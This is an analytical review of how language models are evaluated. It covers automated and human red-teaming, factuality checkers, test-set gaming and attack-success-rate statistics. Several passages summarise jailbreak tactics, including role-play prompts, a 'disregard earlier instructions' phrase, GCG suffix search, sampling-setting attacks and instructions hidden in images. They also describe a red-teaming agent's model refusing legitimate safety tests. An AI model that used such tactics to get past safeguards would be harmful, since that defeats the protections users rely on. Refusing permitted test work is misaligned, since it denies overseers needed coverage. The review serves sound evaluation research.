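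A single model, Kimi K2 Instruct from the Chinese company Moonshot, acted as both attacker and judge. (Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* calls it Kimi 2.5.) The judge's scores guide the attacks, so the attacks can drift towards the judge's mistakes, as the toxicity attacker's did with its questions about cats. Mazeika and colleagues had already warned that evaluating an attack with the same measure it optimises "can lead to substantial gaming", and recommended a separate classifier for the final count. Using the same model for both roles adds a further risk, because the judge may share the attacker's misunderstanding of what counts as real harm.

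Dreadnode chose Kimi mainly because the company needed a model that would refuse fewer tests, rather than for its accuracy as a judge. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the agent sometimes refused to set up legitimate tests because the model running it interpreted the operator's goal as harmful. Highly aligned models did this for sensitive categories such as self-harm and chemical or biological weapons. These refusals limit coverage of the harms that a safety team most needs to test. Dheekonda said that full evaluations of chemical and biological weapons and of child safety were still in progress.

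No one had formally compared the agent with human experts either, which Dheekonda and colleagues say would require a controlled experiment with experts as the baseline. They claim to have cut the work from "weeks to hours", but only the three hours were timed, in the case study. The weeks come from experience. Dheekonda thinks skilled people are still better at long chains of reasoning, manipulation that depends on context, and new kinds of attack with little history to draw on. That seems likely, since the system's strength is its catalogue, but he hasn't measured it.

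### Ageing prompts and unrun probes

A fixed list of prompts loses value once it is public, because developers can train on it. Wang and colleagues worried that someone might tune a model to pass their tests, but did not measure whether anyone had. An experiment in *HarmBench* suggests what such tuning could do. The researchers trained a small model to withstand one attack, which searches for strings of characters that make a model comply. That attack then succeeded in 5.9% of cases, compared with 31.8% against the 7B version of Llama 2. The model also became more resistant to other attacks, but improved less against those that worked differently, for example by having a model rewrite the request. Anyone who tested only with the first attack would have overestimated how much safer the model had become.

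Test suites also become outdated even when no one cheats. One test in *DecodingTrust* used questions about 2023 events that were too recent to be in GPT-4's training data, and gave the model credit for responding that it didn't know. The training data of a model trained in 2026 probably covers those events, so the same questions now test recall. Once Perspective has shut down, no one will be able to compute the toxicity scores for a new model either. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of workshops on trustworthy language technology, fairly describes the suites of 2023 and 2024 as "valuable snapshots" of a single point in time.

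Toolmakers have tried several ways to keep models from being trained or tuned on the tests. Wang and colleagues published their first prompts but said they would keep newly generated ones private. This protects the test, but outsiders cannot check whether the new prompts are any good. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 behaviours for development and forbade tuning on the other 410, a rule that depends on voluntary compliance. In TrustGen, one module gathers fresh material, for instance by using a web-browsing agent, a second turns it into test cases, and a third varies the wording. Huang and colleagues argue that this greatly reduces the risk that a model has seen the test before. But if the questions change between two rounds of testing, a change in the score may come from the questions rather than the model. Running the old model on the new test would solve this, as long as the old model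 is still available.

Dreadnode relies on human review to correct the judge's mistakes. An operator can reclassify any finding, and the system recalculates the totals. The Llama Scout study left 573 findings to review, 232 of them marked critical, and Help Net Security warns that a dashboard full of such labels is easy to mistake for security. Reviewing findings catches only false alarms, because a harmful reply that the judge scored as harmless never becomes a finding. To estimate how many harmful replies the judge missed, someone has to read a random sample of the replies that passed.

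The last difficulty is that a clean report covers only the probes that someone ran, and no reply fully resolves it. Dheekonda and colleagues concede that new attacks keep appearing and no fixed catalogue can be complete. For example, the bookshop's chatbot could pass every probe in garak and still name the murderer to a customer who asks about the suspects one at a time.

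## Factual reliability: automated fact-checkers and human annotators

Truthfulness is one of the dimensions the trust suites measure. It is fairly easy to score when a question has one short answer. A long answer may contain twenty statements, some true and some false, so an auditor has to split it into individual statements before scoring it.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Suppose a customer asks the bookshop's chatbot who Agatha Christie was, and it replies: "Agatha Christie was born in Torquay in 1890. During the First World War she worked in a hospital dispensary. Her first novel introduced Miss Marple." An auditor splits this into four claims: the place of birth, the year of birth, the wartime job and the debut of Miss Marple. The auditor then looks for evidence on each claim and marks it supported or unsupported. The first three are supported, but the fourth is not, because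 Christie's first novel introduced Hercule Poirot.

Precision is the share of claims that are supported, so 3 supported claims out of 4 is 75%. *FActScore* (2023), an early automated method, measures only precision, so a model can raise its score by saying less. A chatbot that replied only "Agatha Christie was born in 1890" would get 100%.

Recall measures how much of a good answer is present. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, combined the two in a measure called F1@K, where K is the number of supported facts that a reader wants. If the customer wants six, recall is 3 out of 6, or 50%, and the score is

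F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 ÷ 1.25 = 0.6

This kind of recall gives every fact equal weight, which *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists among the assumptions behind claim counting. If the chatbot added that Christie was English, a woman and a writer, precision would rise to 86%, recall to 100% and F1@K to 0.92, but the customer would have learned almost nothing more and would still be wrong about Miss Marple.

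The score also depends on what the search finds. If the auditor found only a page describing Christie as a wartime nurse, it might mark the claim about the dispensary as unsupported. Precision would then fall to 50%, even though the claim is true.

### SAFE and the paid annotators

Wei and colleagues built the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, or SAFE, to automate these steps. A language model splits the answer into self-contained facts, discards those irrelevant to the question, runs Google searches on the rest and decides whether the results support them. The researchers compared SAFE's verdicts on 16,011 facts with those of human annotators from an earlier dataset. According to The Decoder, the two agreed on 72% of the facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76 cases and the annotators in 19, while neither was right in 5. SAFE cost $0.19 per answer and the annotators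 $4.

Neither The Decoder nor VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports who settled the 100 disagreements. Whoever did might have favoured SAFE's verdicts if they had seen its search results.

Even if the referee made no mistakes, the comparison shows that SAFE was more accurate than these annotators, but not how accurate it was. If the 100 cases were typical and all the verdicts the two sides agreed on were correct, SAFE was right about 93% of the facts and the annotators about 77%. Both figures are upper limits, because the two sides could agree and both be wrong. If they were both wrong on a tenth of the facts they agreed about, the figures would be 86% and 70%, and SAFE's lead would still be 16 points.

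The 72% agreement is also weak evidence of reliability. When most claims are true, two people who mark nearly everything as true will usually agree, whether or not they check anything. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), pairs of annotators with degrees in the relevant field judged claims written by language models. In the arts and humanities, they gave the same verdict 73% of the time, but their agreement corrected for chance was only 0.06 out of 1.

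Wei and colleagues called SAFE's performance "superhuman". According to VentureBeat, the AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that this might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker", and compared the claim to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. It is unclear how hurried SAFE's annotators were, but other raters have described severe time pressure. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a newspaper interview with a woman who rated answers from Google's Gemini. Her time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words.

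### Checkers against experts

An obvious way to address Marcus's objection is to compare the checker with experts who have enough time. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims from research reports written by AI. Each had published a peer-reviewed paper in the area as first author and had proposed the questions that the reports answered. They knew that some of the claims were hidden tests, which they had to pass to receive full pay.

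The specialists judged only 60.8% of the 143 hidden test claims correctly. The researchers had planted an error in 120 of these claims, so rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. At least 33 of the specialists' 56 mistakes must have been on altered claims, since only 23 claims were unaltered. Altered claims are hard to catch because they read like the rest of the report and may differ from the truth by a missing qualifier or a reversed cause and effect.

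The specialists did much better when they reviewed an AI agent's verdicts and reasons. In the first such round, the agent alone was right on 73% of the hidden tests, and the specialists reached 80% after considering its arguments. Its arguments led them to correct their answers on 32 claims and to abandon the right answer on 4. After two more rounds with stronger agents, the specialists reached 90.9%, though some of the gain may have come from looking at the same claims again.

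Huang and colleagues also ran SAFE, which had beaten paid annotators on another set of facts, on the full test set of 621 claims. Even with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it matched the final labels 55.9% of the time, while accepting every claim would have scored about 60%. SAFE wrongly rejected 59% of the supported claims. It relies on short search snippets, and the evidence for a research claim is often scattered through a long paper.

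The researchers' own checker reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them. It scored 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. These scores can't be compared with the specialists' 60.8%, which covers only the hidden tests. They are also probably somewhat inflated, because versions of this checker had proposed corrections to the labels later used to score it. The checker costs $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, far more than SAFE's $0.19 for a whole answer.

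On SciFact, an older collection of scientific claims, the checker at first matched 84.6% of the labels. The researchers then examined the disagreements, judged many of the labels to be wrong, and raised their estimate of the checker's accuracy to 94.7%. Some of those labels probably were wrong, but a review limited to disagreements can only raise the checker's score, because it leaves out cases where the checker and the label are both wrong in the same way. The SAFE study's sample of 100 disagreements had the same limitation.

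### Current factuality tests

Several newer tests ask questions that have a single short answer. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a cleaned-up version of a popular OpenAI test of what models know without searching. It keeps 1,000 of the original 4,326 questions. The removed questions include most of the 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded, as well as questions whose sources contradicted one another. The new version also specifies an acceptable range for numerical answers, and this change alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4.

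The researchers then removed questions that all the leading models got right. This lowered the score to 55.6, which was the best in September 2025. The score therefore depends partly on how hard the researchers wanted the test to be. It is useful for ranking models, but it doesn't mean that Gemini got nearly half of ordinary questions wrong.

Graders can still disagree about short answers. The reference answer to one question is that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 200 stars an hour, and a model answered three a minute, or 180 an hour. To find such cases, Haas and colleagues had the automated grader mark each reply ten times, then read the replies whose verdicts varied most. This method finds replies that the grader marks inconsistently, but not those it misgrades the same way every time.

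*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) combines four tests: questions about images, questions answered from memory, questions that require a web search, and long answers based on a supplied document. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led in December 2025 with an average of 68.8. It scored 83.8 with search but only 46.1 on images, so the average is a poor guide to its performance on either test. Newer models have come out since these results.

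Evaluators also have to choose how to score a model that declines to answer. On the memory test, OpenAI's o3 answered nearly every question and got 57.0% of all questions right, compared with 55.7% for GPT-5. But GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions and got 64.3% of those it attempted right, compared with 58.2% for o3. A company that considers false statements worse than unanswered questions would prefer GPT-5, even though o3 got more of the total right.

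*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) used an automated judge to check every claim in four models' long answers about current events, given in response to 3,135 political prompts. It scored neutrality separately. The results are from May 2026.

| Model | Claims per answer | Claims marked false | Answers with a false claim | Answers judged neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.9 | 0.85% | 8.9% | 74.8% |
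| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.07% | 24.6% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.30% | 41.1% | 82.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.62% | 42.9% | 70.1% |

A smaller share of Grok's claims than Claude's are false, but more of Grok's answers contain a false claim, partly because it makes more claims per answer. GPT-5.5 looks far more accurate than the others, but the judge that checked the claims ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The judge could search the web, which should help, but it may still overlook errors it would make itself. Cheng and colleagues used judges from two companies for their document test because models tend to favour their own outputs.

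Wilde and colleagues compared their judge with fact-checking experts on about 300 claims. The experts agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.39 after correction for chance. They often differed over how strict to be, for example about whether "most states" say that the UN Security Council has a legitimacy problem. The judge rejected more claims than the experts did. Senior fact-checkers reviewed over 200 claims that the judge had rejected and the experts had accepted, and found that 60% were wrong or at least open to a serious objection. In one, a model had written that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

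Tests also differ in what they count as an error. *NewsBench* counts a claim as false only if evidence clearly contradicts it, so ambiguous claims are not counted as false. SAFE and similar checkers count a claim against the model if they find no support for it.

### Faithfulness to a supplied text

An answer is faithful if it stays true to a text that the user has supplied, whether or not that text is correct. Cheng and colleagues' judges made many mistakes when checking faithfulness, although it seems easier to check than truth because all the evidence is in one place. The researchers tested the judges on 320 answers that people had already rated. Their published rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 unfaithful answers and wrongly rejected 42 of the 252 faithful ones, while GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly rejected 69. If the judges made errors at the same rates on the leaderboard,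 a model that was always faithful would score about 78. The best score was 74.2, so the judges' errors may account for most of that model's shortfall from 100.

Red-teaming can also test whether a model's answers are faithful to a source text. Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, had attacking models write questions about 500 short passages for two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to answer. Some questions were easy, some were difficult, and others contained a false premise. For instance, a question about the Normans might assume that they came from southern France and ask how this influenced their architecture. Three models then voted on whether each answer was faithful to the passage. All three had also written questions, and one was the larger Llama, which therefore judged its own answers.

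Questions with false premises produced the most unfaithful answers, at 7.6% for the smaller Llama and 7.9% for the larger, about twice the rates for difficult questions. However, the choice of judge made a much bigger difference than the choice of question. Across all the questions put to the larger Llama, one judge rated 0.15% of the answers unfaithful and another rated 18.7% unfaithful.

The majority vote matched a reference judge, GPT-4o, more than 93% of the time, but unfaithful answers were so rare that a judge that passed everything would have done about as well. The vote's F1 score for unfaithful answers, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.325 out of 1. Alotaibi and colleagues made no formal comparison with people, though one of them informally checked about 100 outputs from each setting.

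A proper human check could have explained the odd result that Phi-3.5-mini, one of the smallest models, was the most successful attacker. It may have been good at planting false premises, or it may have written muddled questions that confused the judges.

In the study's second experiment, on summaries of Arabic texts, readers can easily mistake a judge's strictness for a summariser's unfaithfulness. The paper's text describes Jais-70B as the least faithful summariser, with a rate of 15.67%, but according to the table, this is the share of summaries it rejected as the judge. As a summariser, it had a rejection rate of 6.8%, lower than GPT-4o's 10.6%.

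### What a single try conceals

Models often give different answers to the same question, so a model that passes a test once may fail it the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this with 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The prompts come in groups of four close variants. The top five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on single tries, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group.

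Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that errs at random 3% of the time will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. But a user who relies on the model every day also experiences these accumulated errors.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and Kelly and colleagues built the exam from prompts that at least one model had already failed. The 85.8% figure is therefore a poor guide to how consistently models state facts in writing. Asking the same question repeatedly can still help test written facts. If the bookshop's chatbot brings up Miss Marple in one reply out of twenty, a single test will probably miss the error. Software can ask the question a hundred times overnight, which few human testers would have the patience to do. Repetition doesn't expose a falsehood that the model states every time, because its answers are consistent.

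### Misleading answers made of true claims

Suppose a customer asks the chatbot whether a certain novel would suit a ten-year-old. It replies that the narrator is twelve, the book is short and it won a prize. All three claims are true, so precision is 100%, and recall is also 100% if K is three. But the chatbot hasn't mentioned the torture scene in chapter four. A person looking for falsehoods would consider what the customer will believe after reading the reply, and if they knew the book, they would see the problem at once. A claim-checker would miss it because it checks only the claims in the reply.

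Splitting an answer into separate claims can also remove the implication that makes it misleading. For example, "The detective resigned after the money disappeared" becomes one claim that the detective resigned and another that the money disappeared. Both may be true even if the resignation had nothing to do with the money. Huang and colleagues add that a claim may match its source even when the source is outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

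Some automated tests look for omissions, but a person usually has to anticipate them. For the image questions in the FACTS suite, people listed the essential facts for each question, and an answer that leaves out too many of them fails. The document test disqualifies evasive replies, such as one that explains a fall in revenue by saying only that the company "faced challenges". Alotaibi and colleagues instead had models extract the claims from an article and count how many appeared in a summary. Without an agreed list of what matters, the result depended mostly on the judge. For the same set of summaries, the average was 14% with GPT-4o as the judge and 80% with the Arabic model ALLaM.

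*NewsBench* suggests that software can take over more of this work once people have defined the fault to look for. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals helped write rules for judging whether an answer is neutral, including whether it frames an issue from one side. Agreement between experts was 0.72 when they applied these rules, compared with 0.39 when they judged whether claims were true. The automated judge also matched the experts more closely on neutrality than on truth. GPT-5.5 had by far the fewest false claims but came third of four for neutrality. The rules for deciding which way a slanted answer leans also take account of omissions, but they cover only the American left and right, so they would not help with the torture scene.

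## Human red-teaming programmes: what they find and what they miss

Human red-teaming programmes recruit people to discover faults such as slanted framing or missing facts, which software can look for once people have described them. The human comparisons so far have been small. In one, 16 people had five minutes each with LLaMA2. Four programmes with more people or more time show more clearly what human testers find and what they overlook.

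### How programmes choose, brief and pay testers

For its 2022 study, Anthropic hired 324 American crowdworkers, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. It asked them to make a chat assistant say obnoxious, offensive or harmful things and let them choose the topic. Each worker first wrote down a plan. After every message, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave two chances per turn to catch a failure. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations and could finish at least two sets of five an hour.

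The public exercise at DEF CON 31, a hacker convention in Las Vegas in August 2023, set 21 challenges, such as extracting a hidden credit card number and making the model invent a US law. Participants had 50 minutes, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. They submitted the conversations they thought had succeeded and earned points for those the graders accepted. The top three each won a graphics card worth $4,500. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists eight developers whose models participants tested, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic.

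Microsoft has a permanent red team. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that the team starts from the damage a product might do and works backwards to how an attacker or an innocent user could cause it. It describes each case by the system, the kind of person the team imitated, the steps, the weakness and the consequence. Product teams then fix the weaknesses.

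OpenAI recruited outside experts in fields from chemistry to child safety to test GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), in the first phase ten of them tested an unfinished version, and in the last phase 65 tested the nearly finished model in a phone app. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI's testers usually record the conversation, the type of risk, its severity and their reasons for that rating.

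| Programme | Testers | Period or time limit | Amount of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 324 crowdworkers | No fixed limit | 38,961 attacks on 12 versions of an assistant |
| DEF CON 31 | 2,244 visitors | 50 minutes each | 17,469 conversations with eight developers' models |
| Microsoft | In-house team | 2021 to October 2024 | Over 80 operations on more than 100 products |
| OpenAI (GPT-4o) | More than 100 outsiders from 29 countries | March to June 2024 | Four phases on successive versions of one model |

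Anthropic used a language model to help choose red-teamers for a test of its safeguards, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The model graded applicants' answers for effort, skill and ethics, and the company admitted the applicants with the highest scores.

### Faults that people noticed

GPT-4o's testers found rare cases in which the model imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI's automated tests were badly suited to finding this fault. The company had converted written test questions into speech, and in most of these tests it scored only the words of the reply. A transcript reads the same whoever's voice is used, so scoring it could not reveal the imitation.

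Once OpenAI knew about the problem, it trained the model to use approved voices and built a classifier that stops the conversation if the voice changes. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and 4% to 5% of its alarms were false. OpenAI also reused human findings when testing the image generator DALL-E 3, by having GPT-4 write many more test prompts based on the human testers' prompts.

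In Microsoft's examples, testers used knowledge of the whole product. One model usually refused harmful requests that testers typed but often complied when they put the same instructions in a picture. A video-processing product had an outdated component with a well-known security flaw, which a test of the language model alone would have missed. Testers also posed as users who were grieving or considering self-harm, and Microsoft is working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for judging the replies to such users.

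Bullwinkel and colleagues argue from these cases that people remain essential, but they don't count what people and tools each found in the same product. The cases show what an experienced person thinks of trying, but don't establish that a well-configured tool would have missed it.

As the number of products grew, Microsoft's red team found it impractical to test everything by hand. PyRIT, Microsoft's kit for scripting attacks, helped most once a tester had chosen an objective. Running attacks at scale also helped the team estimate how often a failure occurs. PyRIT's language-model judges worked well for hate speech and sexual content but were less reliable for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team consulted experts.

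Anthropic had found earlier that showing a model 14 examples of good conversations made it less toxic on a fixed set of prompts. In its red-teaming study, the same technique made no discernible difference against human attackers. The researchers suspect that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than a conversation with someone trying to cause trouble.

### Uneven effort and fashionable tactics

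A large number of testers doesn't guarantee a wide range of attacks. In Anthropic's red-teaming programme, about 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, and some workers were much better than others at getting harmful replies. Because Mechanical Turk workers earned more by finishing faster, some reused a template that asked for an insult starting with a given letter, changing only the letter and the target group. Nobody tried to get harmful computer code, although the models had been trained partly on code.

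A few Anthropic employees, testing informally, found that the assistant would produce offensive material if they asked it to play a malevolent character. None of the crowdworkers' 38,961 attacks used that tactic. The study paid the crowdworkers at least $60,000, and the researchers estimate that engineering and computing raised the total cost at least tenfold.

Role-play was popular by DEF CON 31. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) reports that participants assigned the model a role 2,413 times and succeeded in 9.8% of these attempts, compared with 15.5% of all conversations. They told a model to disregard its earlier instructions 580 times, and this never worked. Asking a model to explain its steps succeeded in 28% of cases, but participants tried it only 175 times. People seem to have brought tricks they had heard about, and they had little time to learn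 which ones still worked.

The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, show how unevenly participants spread their effort. The credit card challenge attracted 2,350 conversations, while false information about citizens' rights attracted 275 and inconsistent answers caused by excessive caution about minorities attracted 191. Participants averaged about eight conversations each for 21 challenges, based on the totals in the slides, although the slides give the average as 3.82. A low count of failures in a neglected category would therefore be weak evidence about the models.

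Harder targets expose differences in skill. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98% of them solved the introductory task, but only 34% solved the final one. A company that hired one of these players at random would probably get someone who had not broken the strongest defence.

Prizes can direct testers towards a neglected or urgent problem. In October 2026 the security company Gray Swan relaunched Arena, its website for red-teaming contests, with $300,000 in prizes for hijacking AI agents through indirect prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

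Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson thinks people without a technical background can still become competent. The new site offers beginners' challenges and training certificates.

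### Disagreement about success

Once a tester has provoked a reply, someone has to decide whether it counts as a failure. Anthropic had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 attacks that other workers had carried out. Agreement among the reviewers and the attacker on a five-point scale was 0.32 after correction for chance. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating. These figures are no better than those for people rating toxic comments. For requests about making drugs or bombs, the researchers weren't sure that the workers knew enough to judge whether the answer was dangerous.

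This disagreement affects the study's best-known result, that assistants trained on human preferences become harder to attack as they grow larger. The result comes from an automated harmlessness score, while the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. Anthropic had also trained these assistants to earn high scores from the same kind of scoring model, so good scores were expected, as the researchers acknowledge. The larger assistants may have been safer, or they may only have been better at earning high scores.

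The DEF CON figure of 15.5% is an average over very different systems. According to the organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some developers supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete services with extra safety layers. The conversations were not labelled by developer, so the figure cannot be used to rank the systems.

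Some of the successful attempts also looked like ordinary use. One participant asked for Florida's economic output in 2500, and the chatbot supplied a figure. The organisers rightly counted this as a failure of the model, but a curious customer could have asked the same question. Microsoft's team thinks a harmful reply to an innocent user is probably worse than the same reply to an attacker.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also point out that when a prompt produces a harmful response, testers often don't know how likely it is to work again, why it worked or which other prompts would do the same. Security engineers, by contrast, can usually reproduce and explain a conventional software flaw. Testers can estimate how likely a prompt is to work by repeating it. When Microsoft tested an image generator for gender bias, the team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.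 Repeating a whole exercise is much harder, because a new team given the same brief will probably try different prompts.

### Scripted tests, red-teaming and ordinary use

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which the US standards institute NIST applied three kinds of testing to the same applications. Five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks. A TV guide had to avoid spoilers, a meal planner had to respect dietary needs, and a travel planner had to give accurate information. Each application received a fixed list of prompts, attacks by red-teamers, and questions from people using it normally. Annotators then assessed 508 of the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires.

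NIST (2025) published example scores for one application per task. They run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the application doesn't do what its task requires.

| Application | Scripted prompts | Red-teaming | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each kind of testing produced the highest score for a different application, so a company that used only one kind could have missed the worst result. However, the scripted scores are based on very few prompts, eight for the meal planner and three for the TV guide.

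Annotators rated the TV guide's conversations with ordinary users as slightly less risky than the red-team ones, at 3.58 compared with 3.75. The users' questionnaires raised the total score for ordinary use. Their answers scored 0 for risk on whether the guide had revealed spoilers, but 5 on whether it was unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying. Perhaps the guide avoided spoilers by telling people very little. Under NIST's rules, withholding permitted information is also a violation, and ordinary users are well placed to notice it because they want the information.

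Even with written rules, the annotators could not determine in 111 of 964 risk assessments whether the application had broken a rule. NIST followed the pilot in September 2026 with a planning manual for such evaluations.

### Strain on testers and control by developers

Anthropic let its workers avoid topics that upset them and gave reviewers a preview so they could skip disturbing conversations. In 49 survey responses from 15 reviewers, the average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. Some reviewers called the work fun. This is encouraging, but the survey was optional and covered people who had chosen to continue.

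Red-teaming can be harder for people whom the model's output insults. Their experience helps them recognise stereotypes, but it may also make provoking them more painful. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from stereotyped groups tried to elicit harmful replies for up to 45 minutes. They succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts. They rated effort highest on a standard workload questionnaire, and the paper describes the task as emotionally taxing. One participant asked to stop ten minutes early.

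Developers also limit what testers can find by choosing which version of a model to give them. According to Ahmad and colleagues, testing a model without safeguards shows its underlying abilities but not how the finished product will behave. Testing the released product is realistic but happens after the public has gained access. An update can make the results of either test obsolete. Gray Swan's public contests use only models with safeguards, while in its private contests, vetted testers who sign confidentiality agreements sometimes get models without them.

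### Whether red-teaming reassures without informing

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, including DEF CON 31 and tests of GPT-4 and early Claude models. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Only half produced public examples of the behaviour, and developers often gave few details of how they fixed it. Employees may hesitate to recommend blocking their own company's product, while outsiders who would recommend it often lack the power to block a release. The researchers conclude that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning precautions that mainly serve to reassure people.

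No model was held back, but that is weak evidence for this charge, since a developer may have repaired the faults before release. The lack of disclosure is stronger evidence, because without details of what testers tried and what changed afterwards, an outsider can't tell whether a model was repaired or only tested.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that in every case people exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Ahmad and colleagues cite the critique and agree that red-teaming is no panacea. They want outsiders to set risk thresholds, and they want some form of accountability for the problems testers discover. OpenAI's handling of the voice fault partly addresses the criticism, because the company disclosed the fault, the repair and the error rates, although it measured those rates itself.

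The organisers of the DEF CON exercise tightened its rules in 2024. The aim was now to find major flaws in a model rather than one-off jailbreaks, according to *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, by a researcher at CSET, a Georgetown University policy centre. Participants earned cash by showing that the documentation of OLMo, an open language model, needed to disclose a flaw (*To Err is AI*, 2024). CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* calls the new focus on process and rigour a step in the right direction. The change made the purpose of the exercise much clearer, but the panel that judged the reports still represented OLMo's own safety programme.

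Red-teaming results can go unpublished even when a government runs the exercise. In October 2024, about 40 researchers at a two-day ARIA event in Arlington, Virginia, found 139 new ways to make leading AI systems fail. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that the results were not published, so developers who weren't involved could not check their own systems for the same failures.

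## When two attack success rates can be compared

Participants at DEF CON 31 succeeded in 15.5% of their conversations, and Dreadnode's agent fully jailbroke Llama Scout in 59.5% of its attacks. These rates don't show that the agent is the better attacker, because the exercises differed in their targets, goals, judges and definitions of an attempt. Most published comparisons look fairer. A paper might report that, against the same model, a new attack succeeds 65% of the time and an older one 40%. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that even then the numbers often don't support the conclusion that the new attack is better.

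### Two conditions

The first condition is conceptual coherence, which means that the two quantities being estimated must be comparable. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40% of patients on the old drug survive for three. Adding more patients would not make this comparison fair. The second condition is that each measurement must be valid.

The threat model specifies what counts as success, the conditions of the attack, and how likely each goal is to come up. The true attack success rate is the probability that an attacker working under those conditions achieves, by that criterion, a goal drawn from that distribution. A real test uses a list of requests to approximate the distribution and a judge to approximate the criterion. Testers also need a rule for combining several tries at one goal into a single result, and this rule can change the rate greatly.

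### How the number of tries changes the rate

Suppose a request succeeds with probability *p* each time someone sends it, and the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *K* tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. Therefore

chance of at least one success in *K* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If a single try succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%.

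The number 392 comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B. Their attack left the request unchanged and varied the settings that control how the model chooses its words. They tried 49 settings and collected eight replies under each, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising reply for the judge, and the attack succeeded on 89% of requests. The other attack, GCG, searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply. The researchers ran 500 steps of this search, sent the final version once, and measured a success rate of 31%.

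Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the 89% estimates how often at least one of 392 replies is a success, while GCG's 31% estimates how often a single reply is. They suggest giving GCG 392 tries as well, using strings from different steps of its search. GCG might still have the lower success rate, but the published figures can't show whether it would.

They also repeated the experiment with 49 replies per request under each setting. On Llama 2 13B, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. Suppose that 20 of 100 requests always work and the other 80 never do. The success rate is then 20% with either one try or 49. If each request instead works one time in five, a single try still succeeds 20% of the time, but 49 tries produce at least one success on practically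 every request. Raising the temperature moved the model towards the second pattern.

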